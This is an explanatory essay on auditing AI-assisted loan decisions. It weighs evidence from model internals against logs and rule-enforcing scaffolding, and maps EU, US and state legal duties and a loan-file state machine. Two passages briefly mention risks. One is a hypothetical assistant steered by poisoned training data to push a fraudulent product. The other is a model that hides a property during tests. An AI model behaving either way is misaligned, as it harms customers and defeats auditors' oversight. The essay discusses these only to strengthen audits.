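# Auditing Automated Decisions: Can Compliance Rest on a Model's Internals, or Must It Be Enforced from Outside?

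## The question, and the parts of an automated decision system

An automated decision system uses software, data and people to make or prepare decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. Many lenders, employers and public bodies now build such systems around AI models. According to ECB Banking Supervision, more than 85% of the large banks under European supervision use AI in some form. An organisation that makes decisions this way must be able to show afterwards what it decided, by which rule and why, and an auditor checks whether it can. People who study these audits disagree about whether the proof should come from inside the model or from ordinary software around it that keeps the records and enforces the rules.

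For example, an applicant for a small consumer loan sends the lender her payslips and bank statements. The lender's language model, an AI model that takes in text and produces text, extracts a monthly income of €3,000 and monthly debt payments of €1,290. These figures give a debt-to-income ratio of 43%, which is above the lender's limit of 40%, so the model proposes a refusal. A loan officer confirms it, and the applicant gets a letter.

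Lenders already work in roughly this way, though the language model seldom makes the final decision. In its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial authorities, describes banks that use generative AI to extract data from financial documents and draft the text behind a credit decision. One medium-sized bank reached "over 80% accuracy" in extracting the data for small-business loans, and human approvers read the result. Banks mostly score applicants with older, simpler technology. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI’s impact on banking*, report from workshops with 13 banks that most of this scoring uses models built from decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions.

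### What an auditor wants to know about the refusal

Suppose the applicant complains, and an auditor wants to know which documents arrived, which version of the model read them, what figures it produced, and who confirmed the refusal and when. Records made at the time are the natural evidence. If nobody kept them, any later reconstruction is partly guesswork.

The auditor also wants to know whether the rules allowed the refusal. Besides the record, this requires the version of the lender's rule in force at the time, including its definitions, such as whether a bonus counts as income. The auditor then has to redo the calculation. Based on the recorded figures, the lender applied its rule correctly, because 43 is above the limit of 40.

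But the recorded figures may be wrong. If the model missed a payslip from a second job and the applicant earns €3,300, her true ratio is 39% and she should have had the loan. The decision is then wrong even though the log is complete and the rule check passes. Any true income of €3,225 or more would have brought her within the limit, so understating her income by €225 is enough to turn an approval into a refusal.

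Why the lender refused this person in particular is harder to explain. The letter gives the reason that her ratio was too high, but leaves out why the model produced €3,000 and whether it would have produced the same figure for someone with the same finances but a different name or way of writing. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) contains a pair of loan applications from the same "Li Wei", a dental hygienist with an income of $55,816 and a credit score of 584, who wanted to borrow $3,064. The model approved the version in flawless English and rejected the one with frequent grammatical errors. Its written reasoning cited the credit score, which was the same in both. One pair doesn't prove that the grammar was the cause, since a language model can give different answers to the same question on two occasions, but it is enough reason for an auditor not to accept the printed reasons as the real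 ones.

The three questions (what happened, whether the rules allowed it, and why it happened to this person) need different evidence, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to another.

### The parts of the system

The language model is only one part of what the auditor has to examine. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and stay the same for every applicant. Its activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input. The weights and activations together are the model internals. The context is all the text the model receives for a case, including the lender's instructions, the applicant's documents and perhaps a passage from a policy manual. The external scaffolding is the ordinary software around the model that assembles the context, holds the case record, checks proposed decisions and keeps the log. The loan officer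 is the human reviewer.

To get from payslips to "€3,000", the model processes text in small pieces called tokens, each of which may be a short word, part of a long one or a few digits. It turns each token of the context into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer uses arithmetic with the weights to change every list, partly by mixing in numbers from earlier tokens. These intermediate lists are called activations. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Software then picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model produces both the income figure and any explanation it writes in this way, one token at a time.

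If the lender uses a random draw, the same payslips can yield different figures on different runs. And if the lender has put its 40% limit only in the instructions, the limit is part of the input text. It shifts the probabilities, usually toward answers that comply, but the arithmetic doesn't rule out an answer that breaks it.

The simplest design nevertheless leaves the whole job to the model. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) describes such a baseline, in which one language model goes straight from the application text and a fixed guidebook to a decision. According to the paper, this design may miss violations "when the decisive fact must be derived rather than read directly". The debt ratio is such a fact, because it has to be calculated from figures in the documents. A lender can avoid this weakness by having the model only read the documents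 and having the scaffolding do the division and the comparison.

Not everyone can look at every part.

| Part | In the loan case | Who can normally inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The fixed numbers of the language model | The company that built the model; the lender too, if it runs its own copy |
| Activations | The numbers the model computed while reading these payslips | Whoever runs the model, if recording was on at the time |
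| Context | Instructions, payslips, bank statements, policy text | The lender, if it kept a copy |
| External scaffolding | Case record, ratio check, log | The lender, and an auditor with access to the lender's systems |
| Human reviewer | The loan officer who confirmed the refusal | The lender, and an auditor who may interview staff |

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sorts investigators by what they can access. White-box access covers the weights and the training data. Grey-box access covers the logs, instructions and configuration of the running system, but not the weights. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. A lender that rents its language model from a technology company has grey-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider this the most common situation in practice, and they expect an outside regulator to start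 with black-box access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) places regulators at grey-box or white-box access instead. The papers probably differ because the first concerns a regulator who arrives after the harm and has to ask for everything, while the second concerns one who already has the power to review documents and logs.

Permission is also of little use if the evidence is gone. Activations are held in processor memory and may be overwritten during a request or between requests. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call recovering them later "largely aspirational" with current tools. The context usually disappears with the request too, unless someone logs it. The weights last much longer, but the lender and the regulator often can't access them. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical example, a financial firm's assistant steers clients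 towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence, the firm reaches medium confidence from its logs, and the regulator reaches low confidence from outputs alone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect this ranking, but they note that nobody has yet evaluated their scheme across a body of real investigations.

### Audit, compliance and evidence

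An audit is a systematic check of an organisation, a system or a process against criteria set in advance. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish internal auditors, who belong to the organisation, from external auditors, whom it hires, and from third-party auditors such as regulators or journalists, whom it does not hire. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, include independence in the definition and observe that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible. That seems right for the applicant, who cannot tell whether the lender's own review of her file was careful. Verma and colleagues also separate auditability from explainability, since an independent party with adequate documents and logs can assess a system against a standard even if nobody can explain how its model works. Much of the dispute is about whether that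 is true of every standard.

Compliance means that both a decision and the way the lender reached it follow the rules that bind the lender. These rules include statutes, which differ in what they require a lender to show, and the lender's own policies, such as the 40% limit.

Evidence is whatever an auditor can examine that bears on whether a claim is true. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) includes test results, monitoring outputs, logs, data and documentation. An auditor with white-box access can also examine weights and activations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers audits of the leading AI companies, also lists structured interviews with staff. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) points out that assurance standards ask auditors to connect each conclusion to sufficient and appropriate evidence. The paper studies one specific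 failure to do this, in which an audit report relies on internal evidence from a different case. An auditor reviewing this refusal would make that mistake by relying on activations recorded from another applicant's file.

Auditing one decision also differs from auditing the whole system. Mökander (2023), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, describes auditing as a structured process that assesses an entity's past or present behaviour against predefined principles, which could cover a single refusal or ten thousand. New York City's required bias audit of hiring tools, which Cen and Alur use as their case study, compares selection rates across sex and race. A lender could pass a test like that and still have refused this applicant because of a misread payslip. It could also have handled her file correctly even though its system turned down one group more often than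 it should.

Choosing a criterion is a particular difficulty of system audits. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score indicated the same risk in each group. Better access to the model would not have settled whether to judge fairness by error rates or by calibration.

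### Inside the model or outside it

One position is that a well-understood model can itself supply the evidence. An engineer who can establish from the weights and activations which inputs move the output, and by how much, can give an auditor more information than any log, which records only what went in and what came out. The idea is hardly controversial for a small decision tree, because an auditor can print the tree and follow the applicant through it. Keeping such a model fixed also helps, and none of the 13 banks that Singh and colleagues met lets a model keep learning once it is in use.

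For large models, the argument for inspecting internals starts from the limits of testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) state the claim in their title, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Cen and Alur (2024) compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to inspecting every component as well. They consider black-box access the indispensable minimum, though not always enough. They like it partly because the answers are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice, whereas human staff can misreport how they decide. *Position* (2026), a paper on behavioural testing in AI governance, challenges that guarantee. A model that suppresses a property during a test can leave the same trace as a model that lacks it, so better testing cannot verify that the property is absent. If this is right, an auditor checking whether the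 lender's model ever relies on nationality would need evidence from inside the model. Whether the internals can supply that evidence is a separate question, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise treating today's internal techniques as indicators rather than automatic proof of a cause.

The opposite position is that only software outside the model can supply the evidence. *SOCpilot* (2026), on language models that help respond to security incidents, makes the engineering case. Instructions in a prompt keep compliance inside the model, leave no repeatable audit trail, and may work differently after the provider updates the model. Fixed rules in separate software record any violations in every run and stay the same until someone changes them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar view from the regulations, which it interprets as applying to systems and decisions. On that reading,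 compliance is more likely to depend on reconstructing inputs, approvals and outcomes than on presenting the model's reasoning text. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that a method centred on internals would make outside auditors dependent on the cooperation of the developer they are supposed to check. It favours tests of behaviour, though, so it supports the doubt about internals but not the case for enforcement software.

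The two camps are partly answering different questions. Logs and rule checks deal with what happened and whether the rules allowed it. The case for internals is about why the model did what it did and what it might do in untested cases. A middle position is that the answer depends on the duty in question. *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) offers some experimental support for this position. Its system wraps a language model in versioned policy modules with an audit record. The system achieved the maximum score of 1.000 for audit completeness but got only 53.8% of the decisions exactly right. Adding fixed rules raised accuracy to 61.2%, but the effect depended so strongly on the task that the paper recommends using such rules selectively. These results measure accuracy, not a lender's ability to prove something to an auditor, but they suggest that outside control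 is more useful for some tasks than for others. A duty to record the refusal and a duty not to disadvantage applicants for their nationality may well require different kinds of proof.

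## What laws and supervisors require to be shown

A lender has to prove only what the rules require, so where the proof should come from depends largely on those rules. For a refused loan, the lender may have to produce a record of events, evidence of how the system behaves over many cases, the reason for one decision, or information about the model's inner workings. Some rules require more than one of these. This section starts with European law because the applicant borrows in euros, but American rules cover the same kind of decision and sometimes set different requirements.

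### The AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its main duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Leaseurope, a federation of European leasing companies, notes that this class includes AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of individuals. The duties were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its recitals cite delays in technical standards and in member states' supervisory arrangements. The 2026 regulation did not change the Act's articles on logging, transparency, human oversight and accuracy.

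Article 6(3) exempts systems from the high-risk class if they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and pose no significant risk, unless they profile people. Reading an income off a payslip seems like such a task, but the model in the example also proposes the refusal, which is hard to call clerical. A lender that used the model only to extract figures would have a better case for exemption, but it would still be debatable because a misread figure can decide the outcome.

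A separate exemption covers systems that were already in service before the start date. Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk duties apply to them only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not foresee in its first assessment and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. Replacing the language model with a newer one could well qualify. A lender that wants to keep the exemption must therefore be able to show which version it was running and when.

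The Act splits the duties between the provider, which develops a system or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds a loan system around a rented language model is both.

*Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The log must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring once the system is in use. The article lists minimum contents, such as the times of each use and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification. For a loan, the lender has to work out for itself that the payslips, the model version, the extracted €3,000 and the officer's confirmation are worth recording. The article doesn't require the log to include activations. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider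 and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and banks must keep them with the records that financial services law already requires. Six months isn't long for a dispute over a loan, so a careful lender would probably keep the logs longer.

Articles 13 and 14 concern the people who use the system's output. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for a deployer to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that state its accuracy and known limitations. The instructions must also describe the system's technical ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", which leaves room for a system without that ability. Article 14 requires that a human overseer be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too readily, and override it. As evidence, the lender could provide training records, a screen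 that puts the payslips next to the extracted income, and statistics on how often officers disagree with the model. If an officer had confirmed ten thousand proposals without changing one, an auditor would have good reason to doubt that the oversight was real.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in those respects over the system's life. These are properties of behaviour, and a lender can test for them by comparing extracted incomes with incomes staff have checked by hand.

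The Act comes closest to requiring information about a model's internals in Annex IV, which sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation. Article 11 requires this documentation to show that the system complies. Point 2(b) of the annex requires a description of the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the key design choices, what the system is designed to optimise for, and the relevance of the different parameters. Point 2(e) requires an assessment of the human oversight measures, including technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. Engineers use "parameters" to mean the weights, and nobody could document the relevance of each of several billion weights. The drafters probably meant something coarser, such as the inputs and settings that matter most, in which case a provider could answer without examining the model's internals. Whether explanations drawn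 from internals would satisfy these points depends on how good the explanations are. Smaller companies may supply the same information on a simplified form, which the Commission has to draw up.

Providers of credit systems check their own compliance, without an outside certifier. Where the Act does require a certifier, Annex VII allows it access to the trained model and its relevant parameters only after it has exhausted other reasonable ways of checking. A supervisory authority, which for a bank is normally the financial supervisor, can demand the documentation of any high-risk system, and can get the source code if documents and tests prove insufficient. The Act therefore treats inspection of a system's internals as a last resort, and for a loan system that inspection extends to the source code but not the weights.

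A lender that rents its model would not have the weights to hand over anyway. The European Union's amending regulation partly addresses this. Article 25(4), as amended, requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply, and breaching this duty can now lead to a fine. The exemption for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose AI models. But the supplier must provide only what compliance requires, judged by the generally acknowledged state of the art, so if tests and documents are enough, the lender has no claim to the activations.

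The amending regulation also makes it easier to test for bias. A lender needs data on ethnic origin to find out whether its system disadvantages an ethnic group, but data protection law generally forbids it to process such data. Providers of high-risk systems were already allowed to do so for this purpose, as an exception. The new rules extend the exception to deployers and to other AI systems, with the same safeguards and only where the processing is strictly necessary.

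Technical standards are supposed to translate these duties into things an engineer can check. EN 18286:2026 covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers. It deals with an organisation's procedures, so meeting it does not show that any particular decision was right. ISO/IEC 24970 covers AI system logs, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Following a European standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only after the Commission has published a reference to it in the Official Journal, and following a draft does not create one.

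### The applicant's right to an explanation in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects (Article 22). It also entitles the person concerned to meaningful information about the logic involved (Article 15(1)(h)).

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what counts as an adequate explanation of an automated decision in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. An algorithm, a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough,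 since she could not be expected to follow it. The Court thought it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

If the scaffolding applies the 40% limit, the lender can easily give the refused loan applicant an answer of this kind. It needs only the rule and the recorded figures to tell her that an income of €3,225 would have been enough. If the language model had gone straight from the documents to a refusal, the lender would have to run the same model on altered payslips to find the income at which the decision changes, and the answer could differ between runs. The Court's words "actually applied" also make it risky for the lender to offer a plausible reason composed afterwards.

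Whether Article 22 covers her case is less clear, because a loan officer confirmed the refusal. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), case C-634/21, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. Article 22 might therefore still apply if the officer routinely accepts the model's proposals, but probably not if the officer reads the payslips and decides independently.

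Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a person was involved in making them. Someone affected by such a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other Union law does not already provide this right. For consumer loans, Directive (EU) 2023/2225 adds a right to an explanation and a human review when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, and member states must apply it from 20 November 2026.

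The start date of Article 86 is open to argument. The European Commission's *Article 86*, a page based on the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, places the right in Chapter IX, and the postponement covers only parts of Chapter III. On that reading, the right took effect with most of the Act on 2 August 2026. However, the rules that define a high-risk system are among the postponed parts, so a lender could argue that until December 2027 no system counts as high-risk and the right cannot apply.

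The lender's explanation would have to say that a model extracted the applicant's income and proposed a refusal, that an officer confirmed it, and that her debt ratio exceeded the limit. It is not clear that the lender would also have to say why the model arrived at €3,000. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. By that measure, the lender should at least give her the €3,000 figure, so that she can notice that her second payslip is missing. She could not check this if she were told only that her debt ratio was too high.

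In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the restriction on solely automated decisions but requires that people receive information about such decisions and be able to contest them and obtain human intervention. The Information Commissioner's Office is preparing a code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

### Credit law and the new state laws in the United States

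The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require an American lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Citing "internal standards" or a failed score is not enough. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. One of the reasons on the rule's sample form, "excessive obligations in relation to income", fits the refused loan almost exactly. Lenders must also keep the application and related records for 25 months after notifying a consumer of the decision.

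That reason would be accurate even if the model had misread her income, because the lender did consider the debt ratio. Regulation B alone would therefore not reveal the mistake. The regulation is harder to satisfy when the language model decides alone, because the lender must know which factors influenced the model before it can name them. In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars on how the duty to give reasons applies to complex algorithms. Such circulars only interpret the law, so the statute and the regulation require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons regardless of the circulars' current status.

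The statute also prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and national origin. A lender breaks the law if it treats two equal applicants differently on one of these grounds. A second test, disparate impact, applies to a neutral rule that falls more heavily on one group without adequate justification. Federal policy has turned against this test, and the bureau moved to strike it from Regulation B in November 2025. An auditor needs different evidence for each test. Approval rates by group can reveal a disparate impact, but showing that a model treated a particular applicant differently because of her national origin requires a way to isolate the cause.

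Colorado has gone further than federal law in specifying records. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the governor signed an act on 14 May 2026 replacing the state's earlier law on high-risk AI. The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology whose output materially influences a decision about credit, employment, housing, insurance and several other matters. It excludes calculators and tools that an individual uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. The loan model is covered because its proposed refusal is a recommendation. The lender must give notice before using the system. Within thirty days of a refusal, it must describe the decision and the system's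 role in plain language, and tell the applicant how to find out the system's name, version and developer and the kinds and sources of personal data it used. A creditor whose federal notice already contains all of this does not have to send another. The lender must keep the records needed to demonstrate compliance until three years after the decision.

The refused applicant can also ask the lender to correct wrong personal data. The bill excludes opinions, predictions and scores from correction, but not facts such as her income. If the model missed her second payslip, she can get the income figure corrected without anyone explaining the model's mistake. The recalculated ratio would then support a new application or a reconsideration of the old one.

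She can also request a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, must consider the available primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output, but the Colorado General Assembly specified that this does not require anyone to disclose source code, model weights or other trade secrets. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the act, and until 2030 a company normally gets sixty days to fix a violation first, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly.

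California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also require compliance from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and they entitle consumers to notice and to information about the system's logic and the outcome in their case. They apply to lending only to a limited extent because the state's privacy statute exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, including much of what lenders collect from applicants. The regulations also would not cover a system if a loan officer actually reviews the relevant information and has the knowledge and authority to change the decision.

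### What bank supervisors expect

On 17 April 2026 the three US federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software with no such theory behind it. A footnote also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (AI that carries out multi-step tasks with some independence) because both are new and changing fast.

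The guidance covers very little of the loan system. It excludes the language model that reads the payslips and proposes the refusal, because that is generative AI. It normally also excludes the software that checks the debt ratio, which does simple arithmetic and applies a fixed rule. The 40% limit is arguable if the lender derived it from a statistical study of defaults, since this exclusion applies only to rules with no statistical theory behind them. The case record and the log are excluded because they don't estimate anything. If the lender added one of the decision-tree scoring models that banks commonly use, the guidance would cover that model but not the rest of the system.

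The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the narrower definition as an attempt to make the guidance cover fewer systems and to remove banks' doubts about simple tools. Excluding a ratio check is reasonable, but excluding the language model is odder, since it is the part of this system most likely to make an unexpected mistake. Still, in the same footnote, the agencies expect a bank to determine the right controls for anything outside the guidance through its general risk management.

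The guidance sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the companion bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), confirms that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. The agencies can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In the same bulletin, the OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring and announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

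Under the Federal Reserve's advice, validating a model includes assessing its design and comparing its outputs with what later happened. The advice does not favour internal or outside checks. Where the theory behind a model is hard to evaluate, the Federal Reserve accepts that interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models may be more practical. It expects a bank to understand the design of a vendor's model and monitor the results even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

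The Financial Stability Board's sound practices on AI do not bind lenders either. The Board makes recommendations, and national authorities decide what to do with them.

### The duties side by side

| Duty | What the lender must show for the refused loan | Kind of proof | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | An automatic log of relevant events, kept for at least six months | Record of events | From 2 December 2027 |
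| AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions that let staff interpret the model's output | Behaviour, with general information about how the system works | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A trained officer who could have overridden the refusal | Behaviour of system and staff | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Adequate and consistent accuracy and robustness | Behaviour | From 2 December 2027 |
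| AI Act, Annex IV, points 2(b) and 2(e) | General logic, design choices, relevance of parameters, aids to interpretation | Inner workings, in general terms | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Reason for one decision | Start date arguable |
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | Reason for one decision | In force |
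| Regulation B, reasons and records | Specific principal reasons, with records kept for 25 months | Reason for one decision, record of events | In force |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act, discrimination | No different treatment on a prohibited ground | Behaviour | In force |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notices, system version, data sources, a real human review | Record of events, reason for one decision | From 1 January 2027 unless litigation delays it |
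| California privacy regulations | The system's logic and the outcome, where no human was properly involved | Reason for one decision | From 1 January 2027, with much lending data exempt |
| US bank guidance of April 2026 | Sound design and good results, for statistical models only | Behaviour, some inner workings | Not enforceable |

### Does compliance require a stable, verifiable state space?

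Engineers often describe a controlled process by its state space, meaning the states it can be in and the permitted transitions between them. A loan file, for example, can move from "documents received" to "refusal proposed" and then to "refusal confirmed". None of the duties in the table explicitly requires a lender's system to have a state space that stays the same and that an outsider can check, so it is too strong to claim as a general premise that a lender cannot comply without one. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200 does describe AI systems by their states, but none of these duties makes it a legal requirement.

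Some duties imply that a case file must move through distinct states, such as "refusal proposed" and "refusal confirmed". In Colorado, the notice must come before the lender uses the system, the refusal starts a thirty-day period, and the applicant's request opens a review. Regulation B also sets deadlines. A lender that cannot tell whether a refusal is proposed or confirmed cannot show that it met them. Article 14 of the AI Act also constrains the order of steps, because an officer can override a proposal only if the file stops before the letter goes out. All these states belong to the workflow, and a paper folder with date stamps could record them. The duties do not address whether anything inside the language model corresponds to "refusal proposed".

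Other duties require the lender to track versions. To identify a substantial modification under Article 12, or to give a Colorado applicant the system's version number, the lender must know which model and settings were in use on a given day. The system may change as often as the lender likes, provided somebody records the changes. A lender with a rented model depends on its supplier for this information. The Colorado General Assembly requires developers to give notice of material updates, including changes to model parameters likely to affect performance.

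Article 15's consistency requirement applies to the model's performance, not its internals. If the model misreads two incomes in every hundred in both January and June, its accuracy has stayed the same, even if the errors fall on different people or the same payslips give €3,000 on one run and €3,300 on another. Large swings of that kind could still breach the article, which also requires resilience to errors and inconsistencies. But a lender would detect them by repeating the test, without needing to examine the model's internal states.

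How a lender can meet the duty to give reasons depends on whether the scaffolding or the language model applies the rule. If the scaffolding compares the ratio with the limit, the reason is in the case record, where an auditor can verify it. If the language model produces the refusal alone, the lender has to establish what caused it, which takes experiments on the model or evidence from its internals. Even then, the law requires a true reason, which is much less than a complete account of every state the model could enter.

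A sound workflow does not settle a claim of discrimination. Every file could pass through the permitted steps in the right order while the model read payslips with foreign names less accurately than others. To rule that out, the lender needs to compare applicants and may also need evidence about the model itself. Point 2(b) of Annex IV is the only duty that explicitly covers a system's inner workings, and a provider can describe the system's general logic and design choices without identifying any state in its activations.

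## What a stable, verifiable state space is

A stable, verifiable state space would help the lender meet several of its duties. Whether a language model could have one, or only the software around it could, depends on what counts as a state. The closest thing to an official definition is in *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC on how people, or other agents outside an AI system, can keep control of it.

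### The definitions in TS 8200

TS 8200 defines a system state as "one of several stages or phases of system operation". A transition is a change from one state to another, or back to the same one, when some condition is satisfied. A finite state machine is a model with a finite number of states and transitions between them. Observation means measuring or otherwise determining a state. Stability is the degree to which a system's parameters and observable characteristics stay the same over a specified period or some other dimension, within a tolerance that can depend on business needs.

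According to a note to the first definition, "internal parameters and observable characteristics" represent a state. An engineer could cite "internal parameters" to justify reading activations, or "observable characteristics" to justify reading a log. ISO/IEC also doesn't prescribe how to observe a state, so the definition doesn't settle whether the state of a loan case is inside the model or outside it.

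The design advice in TS 8200 is easier to apply to business states than to a model's internals. It recommends states that mean something in the logic of the business and last long enough to be tested. Qualified people should be able to observe them, for instance through logs, and defined operations should lead into them. "Refusal proposed" meets all four recommendations easily, whereas a set of activations may last a fraction of a second. ISO/IEC also warns that a deep learning system can always have unidentified states, because nobody can determine all its possible outputs in advance.

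For an audit, a state space is verifiable if an independent party who doesn't trust the lender can establish which state a case was in and whether it got there by permitted steps. Observation by qualified staff isn't enough, because they may work for the lender.

### A loan file as a machine

Computer scientists can describe such a system as a transition system. The University of Washington lecture notes *Transition Systems* define this as a set of states, one or more starting states and a list of the possible steps between states. If the system responds to inputs, a transition function δ can describe the steps, where δ(s, a) is the next state if input a arrives in state s. A state is reachable if some sequence of steps leads to it from a starting state. An invariant is a condition that holds in every reachable state.

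A loan file can be in one of eight stages: received, facts extracted, assessed, refusal proposed, under human review, refused, approved or on hold. Two yes/no flags record whether a reason is on file and whether the applicant contests any of the facts. Katoen's university lecture *Transition Systems* (2019) defines a program's state as its current position and the values of its variables, so a loan file has 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible states. A file starts as "received" with both flags at no. In this version the scaffolding calculates the ratio, and an input that the table doesn't list for a stage changes nothing.

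| From | Input | Condition | To | Change to flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received | Model extracts the figures | None | Facts extracted | None |
| Received | Staff find a document missing | None | On hold | None |
| On hold | Document arrives | None | Received | None |
| Facts extracted | Software calculates the ratio | None | Assessed | None |
| Assessed | Ratio is 40% or less | Not contested | Approved | None |
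| Assessed | Ratio is above 40% | Not contested | Refusal proposed | Reason: yes |
| Assessed | Software refers the file to an officer | Contested | Under human review | None |
| Refusal proposed | Officer opens the file | None | Under human review | None |
| Under human review | Officer confirms the refusal | Reason recorded, not contested | Refused | None |
| Under human review | Officer overrides the proposal | Not contested | Approved | None |
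| Under human review | Officer settles the facts | None | Facts extracted | Both: no |
| Refused or approved | Applicant disputes a fact | None | Under human review | Contested: yes |
| Any other stage | Applicant disputes a fact | None | Same stage | Contested: yes |

The applicant's file moves through six states: received, facts extracted (€3,000 and €1,290), assessed (43%), refusal proposed, under human review, and refused. If she then disputes the income, the file returns to the officer. If he finds the second payslip and corrects the figure to €3,300, the software calculates 39% and the file moves to approved.

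The lender wants two invariants. Every refusal must have a recorded reason, and a human must review contested facts before any final decision. Only the officer can clear the "contested" flag, so a flag still at yes means nobody has settled the dispute. The second invariant therefore forbids any refused or approved file with that flag at yes. The next table covers all 32 combinations.

| Stage | No reason, not contested | No reason, contested | Reason, not contested | Reason, contested |
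|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received | Reachable | Reachable | Unreachable | Unreachable |
| Facts extracted | Reachable | Reachable | Unreachable | Unreachable |
| Assessed | Reachable | Reachable | Unreachable | Unreachable |
| Refusal proposed | Unreachable | Unreachable | Reachable | Reachable |
| Under human review | Unreachable | Reachable | Reachable | Reachable |
| Refused | Forbidden | Forbidden | Reachable | Forbidden |
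| Approved | Reachable | Forbidden | Reachable | Forbidden |
| On hold | Reachable | Reachable | Unreachable | Unreachable |

The invariants forbid five combinations, and no file can reach any of them. It can reach 16 of the other 27.

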